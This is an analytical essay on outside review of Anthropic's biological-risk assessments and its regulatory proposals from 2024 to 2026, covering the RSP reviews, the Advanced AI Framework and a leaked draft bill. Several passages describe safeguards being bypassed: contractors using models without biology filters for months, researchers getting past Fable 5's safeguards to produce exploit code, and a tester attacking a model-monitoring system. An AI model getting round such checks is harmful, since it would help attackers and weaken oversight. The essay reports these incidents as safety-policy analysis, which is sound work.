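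A reviewer under these rules could form and publish an independent judgement. But Anthropic's policy promises reviewers access only to the risk report, not to the model, so they depend on the evidence that Anthropic has collected. The review also begins after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, which would make the reviews more useful to those two bodies.

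The rules bar reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic, but they leave open whether Anthropic may pay for the review, and whether a firm that earns part of its income from building Anthropic's tests counts as having such an interest.

### The reviews so far

METR reviewed the February 2026 Risk Report's section on the risk from automated research, which Anthropic had rated very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it wrote a second review to fit the expected changes, but recommended that readers use the original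 review.

Anthropic did not have to accept this review, since it did not think any model in the report had crossed the research threshold. The episode suggests that a reviewer with this kind of access can disagree publicly and perhaps get the text changed, but the review could not change the decision to release the models.

Outside work has also covered biology. SecureBio, which helped build the virology tests for Opus 4, has written a report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report. It describes how an assessor could publish conclusions after seeing all the non-public data behind Anthropic's judgement and getting answers to follow-up questions. That is more access than the RSP guarantees a reviewer, and it would answer much of the complaint that readers have to take Anthropic's word.

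SecureBio is a capable reviewer but not an entirely detached one. *SecureBio*, an online summary of the firm's part in testing Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, reports that it helped develop several of the automated tests. Deloitte and Signature Science worked on one of them. People who helped write a test know its weaknesses, but they may be slow to notice that it measures the wrong thing.

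### Who tested the 2026 models

Outsiders still built many of the biology tests in 2026, but there is less evidence that anyone outside Anthropic ran them and reached a separate judgement before a release. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites METR's external testing to support its conclusion on automated research. It gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for several risks, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical or biological risks. Government institutes may have tested the model for those risks privately, as they did with Opus 4.

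UK AISI has been useful in testing safeguards. Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that it is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. Anthropic can learn from this testing how easily an attacker could get past its filters, but not how much a model would then help the attacker.

Critics who reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September agreed with Anthropic that the model probably did not reach the novel-weapons threshold. But they objected that this conclusion rested mainly on a small number of experts, who found the model weak in strategic judgement, original ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few, the choice of experts could affect the conclusion as much as the model's abilities.

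The critics also doubted that one automated test, on modelling and designing RNA sequences, had shown everything the model could do. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The critics priced those tokens at $50 and a researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. That estimate is rough, because at those prices the labour alone would have cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. Money is also a poor measure of effort. The critics' suggestion of publishing how the score changes with a larger budget is better, because if the score keeps rising, Anthropic stopped the test too early.

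Their strongest complaint was the lack of an outside assessment, which a shortage of testers no longer seems to excuse. SecureBio has assessed several models for biological risk before their release, most recently OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and published its own report on GPT-5.5. SecureBio's principles call for access to a version of the model without safety filters. It keeps some questions entirely private, and lets developers remove confidential business information from its reports but not unfavourable results. It sometimes asks a developer to cover its costs, and discloses this, but never makes funding depend on the findings. An expert panel for the novel-weapons threshold would be harder to assemble than a set of automated tests, but SecureBio or a similar group could still examine the written feedback from Anthropic's experts and say whether it supports the company's conclusion.

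In May Anthropic also changed its novel-weapons threshold from whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors to whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic said its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording describes the danger more precisely, and Mowshowitz accepted it as a reasonable main scenario, though he worried about looking only at that path. But Anthropic changed the threshold while its models were approaching it, and did not need any outsider's agreement to do so.

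Anthropic also decided how to change its biology filters. In August it retrained the biology classifier on its Fable 5 model to block far fewer harmless requests, a change biologists had good reason to want. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.

### Eleven months without filters

The August Risk Report, published on the 14th, disclosed a failure that better tests of the models would not have found. Anthropic first put its ASL-3 classifiers on a model in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors talk with Claude and rate it to help train it. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations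 for review. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, often without screening that could have stopped even someone seeking a known type of weapon.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included manual vetting of users exempt from the filters. In August the company acknowledged that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised the February rating to low. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, though neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz names who first noticed it. An outside tip in April concerned a separate failure, in which a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off this access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

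To check whether anyone had exploited the longer gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming, leaving 62 others. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

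That is probably right, but the check was weakest for the red-teaming transcripts, where it mattered most. Anthropic wrote that a threat actor could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor. That person's questions would have looked like any other red-teamer's, and staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If one transcript had been malicious, there was about a 92% chance that the sample would have missed it. An outside reviewer with the right clearance could have read the other 348 with a modest amount of work.

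An outside review of the February report under the RSP's rules probably would not have caught the gap, because reviewers would have read an account that left the platforms out. If they had asked which traffic bypassed the filters, Anthropic's staff might well have given a wrong answer in good faith. Finding the problem required someone to send test messages through every route into the models and see which ones the filters blocked. Mowshowitz suspects that a person who claims to have beaten the classifiers may have gone around them instead, which a search for jailbreaks can easily overlook. Anthropic has already allowed a similar test of its system for monitoring its models' internal work. A METR employee attacked that system and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company knew about.

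Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing all this, along with its conclusion that there is now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also published criticism from an internal review by a copy of Claude Mythos 5, which had access to staff messages, documents and code. One criticism was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. A Claude model is hardly an independent judge of Anthropic, but this one had access to more of the company's records than Anthropic promises any human reviewer in the RSP.

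### The misuse report

Some evidence about biological risk exists only in a developer's records. In September Anthropic published its *Threat intelligence report* (2026), a 154-page report on misuse of Claude. It includes five case studies, running from December 2025 to August 2026, of biological research that could potentially help someone develop a weapon. Anthropic had banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Testing a model before release could not have uncovered these cases, because they depend on what particular users asked and who those users appeared to be.

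Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, reviewed the report before it came out. In a statement quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. The newspaper's headline is more cautious, referring only to "possible efforts". The difference matters because much of this research has both peaceful and military uses, and only the conversations and account records could show which use a person had in mind. An expert who reads only the finished report can say how alarming the cases are if Anthropic has described them correctly, but would need the underlying data to check the descriptions or look for cases that Anthropic missed.

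Anthropic can't publish that data because it contains users' private conversations and possibly dangerous science. It could let a few vetted outsiders inspect the five cases in confidence, along with a sample of the conversations its investigators had dismissed. The sample would be more informative than the five cases, because the cases a company caught don't show how much it missed. For roughly the first four months of the period covered, the contractors' conversations did not reach any review system.

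## 2024 to 2026: what Anthropic has asked of lawmakers

In March 2024 Anthropic said it expected the law to require third-party testing eventually. That summer it had to take a position on California's SB 1047. The bill would have required safety protocols much like Anthropic's RSP from developers of models that cost over $100 million to train. The state could have sued a developer whose protocol was inadequate, even if no harm had occurred.

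### The letters on SB 1047

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the state Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with substantial amendments. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning penalties for inadequate precautions that have not yet led to harm. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions were adequate. Its own leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, and applying it to a first product launch still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic said a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily get the rules wrong.

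Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence instead. Each company would write its own protocol, and if a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the company was liable. The state could act before a catastrophe only if a company failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk to public safety.

Using liability to deter careless developers works poorly for biological weapons risk. The damage from a pandemic could exceed the assets of any company, and investigators might never learn which model an attacker had used. A developer that expects to avoid liability, or to go bankrupt before paying in full, has less reason to be careful.

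The legislature adopted many of the amendments. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic (2024) was not certain. The amended bill required audits but let companies ignore the auditors' recommendations. Anthropic thought the audits might produce clear standards and a healthy supply of auditors. It also worried that they might miss the core safety questions, because auditors would have to check compliance with every part of the bill, including its vague duty of "reasonable care". It was also uneasy that the state's Attorney General could still seek court orders before any harm occurred.

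In the letter, Amodei named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable, and thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. According to the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the bill, Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts to advise on what should come next.

### Disclosure without outside assessors

Anthropic asked for much less in 2025. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from biological weapons, and a system card for each model. Developers would certify their own compliance, and lying about it would be illegal. They would not have to let outsiders test their models or review their conclusions.

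Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because testing methods go out of date within months. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but not against requiring an outsider to examine whichever tests a company has chosen.

In September Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which California later enacted. The bill required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, report serious incidents within 15 days, and keep their published commitments or pay a penalty. It did not require them to hire an outside assessor, so all four jobs of assessment stayed with the developer. Anthropic suggested improvements, including more detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules, but it did not suggest outside assessment.

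Illinois went further with SB 315, which Anthropic and OpenAI both supported, according to Capitol News Illinois. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the auditors check whether a company has kept to its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). A company could therefore pass by following a weak plan for biological testing.

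### The change of June 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic no longer thought disclosure was enough. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company could foresee that AI might help make biological weapons, but not exactly how the danger would appear or how best to test for it. A law written then might have created pointless work while missing the real risks. He had seen this happen with the RSP, where requirements that matter little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. Transparency was a way to collect evidence until lawmakers could write more targeted rules, and he now believed that "the risks are clearly here".

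Amodei's evidence is mostly about cyberattacks. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary the company published under the same title. His only claim about biology is that the risks "may soon follow".

The difference matters because one danger is easier to demonstrate than the other. If a model finds a software flaw, an engineer can confirm it the same day. Nobody can confirm so quickly that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the largest laboratory trial, by Hong and colleagues, found no clear effect from the models of mid-2025. Mythos Preview shows that a dangerous ability can arrive fast, but not that the next one will be in biology.

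Lawmakers may still have good reason to act before the evidence on biological risks is as strong as the evidence on cyber risks. Amodei writes in a footnote that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. A software company can often patch a flaw in days, whereas a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. Waiting for a biological equivalent of Mythos Preview might mean waiting for an outbreak. This argument supports compulsory testing more firmly than it supports a veto, since testing would provide evidence on whether forecasts about biology are right.

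Amodei again compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain size, and that the government then be able to block or reverse a release.

### How the Advanced AI Framework would work

With the essay, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a detailed proposal mainly for the US federal government. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Start-ups and universities would almost always fall below the financial thresholds, as would a small laboratory with a specialised biology model, however dangerous the model. Anthropic says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

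The framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. It leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's 2025 proposal included.

The developer would first test its own models for each of these risks. It would publish a summary of the results, a system card for each materially more capable model, and a risk report at least every six months. It could redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but a reader of the public report should be able to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with full access.

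Within six months of the law's enactment, the developer would also have to regularly engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review of the risk report, saying whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of each risk. The terms for this review are much the same as those version 3 of the RSP sets for reviewers.

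A developer that chooses its own evaluator will be tempted to choose a lenient one, a problem Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers when the stakes are high. Evaluators would have to certify their independence, and a common industry fund could pay them so that none depended on a single developer.

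Anthropic is less definite about enforcement and offers lawmakers several options. In the main one, a government agency reads the published documents and the evaluator's review, and looks for any of these violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
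4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could require the agency to go through a court. They could also adopt what Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", under which the agency may act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk.

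The FAA certifies a type of aircraft before it carries passengers, but the framework does not say that an evaluator must finish before a model's release. It calls for regular evaluation, and the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed". Unless lawmakers added a deadline, a dangerous model could be on sale for months before anyone outside the company had reviewed it.

### When the evaluator disagrees

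Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, releases a model and rates its biological risk low. Larkspur's evaluator gets past the safeguards repeatedly and obtains help that its specialists believe would let people with basic training make a known weapon. The evaluator publishes a review that finds a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

That finding is enough for the fourth violation, even though Larkspur disagrees, because either party's assessment can establish it. The agency can seek a fine and a ban on Larkspur's next model without settling the scientific dispute. In an extreme case, it can also seek limits on the current model. Larkspur can challenge the remedy in an expedited court review.

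If the evaluator concludes only that Larkspur should have rated the risk moderate, the public learns of the disagreement, but Larkspur could keep selling the model. The framework does not precisely define "significant risk", and a moderate rating may not qualify.

Limiting the agency's discretion is hardest to defend when the evaluator agrees with Larkspur but government scientists, relying on classified knowledge, believe the model is dangerous. The agency can't act on their belief and would have to argue that the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, which is a roundabout way to stop a weapon. In March 2024, Anthropic argued that only certain governments can evaluate some answers about weapons. Under the framework, a government agency should ideally be able to do the evaluator's job, which would solve the problem because the agency's findings would then count. Lawmakers who limit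 the agency's discretion would need to adopt that part too, at least for biology.

Larkspur would have to accept an outside review of its biological risk. Anthropic's policy makes such a review optional and does not guarantee the reviewer access to the model. Anthropic's argument about less careful competitors has little force here, though it is a serious one when deciding whether to pause development. A review requires an evaluator's fee and some staff time, and Anthropic could commission one without waiting for Congress.

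### Voluntary testing and the withdrawal of Fable 5

Federal policy in June 2026 was far from what Anthropic proposed. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A classified process would identify those models by their cyber capabilities alone, and the order does not mention biology. It also states that the relevant section does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

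Biological testing continued separately through CAISI, which still had no veto. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that CAISI's voluntary agreements with major developers cover biosecurity.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

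The dispute was about cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. Neither its account nor the press coverage gives biology as a reason for the directive.

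Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

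Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The directive did not specifically explain the security concern. If the department's discretion had been limited, it probably could not have issued the directive, because no independent evaluator had reported a significant risk.

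Some observers suspected a political motive, because Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute with the Pentagon (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had provoked the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month, which suggests hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation.

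Anthropic afterwards promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power for testing. These promises could help with assessing biological risk, but they are voluntary, and they leave the release decision with Anthropic unless the government again finds a legal power to override it.

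### Three objections to the framework

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear. If he means that the rules would shut out small competitors, the framework's financial thresholds largely address that concern, because a company with $500 million in AI revenue can afford an evaluator. But exempting smaller developers also leaves a safety gap, since a model is no less useful to an attacker when its developer is small.

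The shortage of evaluators is a more practical problem. TechNet, an industry group, objected to the Illinois bill because private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. In its framework, Anthropic concedes the shortage and proposes standards, licences and public or pooled funding to relieve it. But the framework allows only six months before the requirement begins, while Illinois allowed about 18 months for a simpler audit. The shortage is worse in biology, where assigning evaluators at random does little if only two or three organisations have the specialists.

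The withdrawal of Fable 5 was a concrete example of the danger of political vetoes. In response, Anthropic proposes court review, equal treatment of models with equal capabilities, and limits on officials' discretion. Court review and equal treatment seem worth having in any version of the law. Limiting discretion has a bigger drawback, because a rule that stops officials from inventing a risk also stops them from acting on a real one that the evaluator missed.

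### The draft bill of October 2026

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). These risks include the creation or release of a biological weapon.

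According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Even so, an evaluator may want to please a developer in the hope of being hired again.

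An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the June framework, but the two seem to differ on when a model can be blocked. The framework's fourth violation requires a significant risk, and the framework mentions imminence only as a reason for temporary measures before a court has ruled. Under the draft bill, a model could reportedly be blocked only if the risk was imminent. Anthropic had used similar wording in July 2024, when imminent catastrophic risk was one of the few grounds on which it would let California act before any harm occurred.

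Imminence is a particularly poor test for biological weapons, because making one takes planning, materials and laboratory work. A model could greatly increase the chance of an attack over the next two years without making an attack imminent on the day of its release, when blocking the model would do the most good.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. The claim about stopping models is plausible because the Commerce Department halted Fable 5 with the June directive without publicly showing that anyone was in imminent danger. But the bill would have this effect only if it replaced such powers instead of adding to them.

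The draft would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic had said in the framework that Congress should do this only if it enacted rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. A bill limited to imminent risks would not meet that condition. By 20 October, Anthropic had said it would revise the draft after the criticism from safety advocates (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). For biological risk, the most useful revision would restore the framework's test of significant risk.
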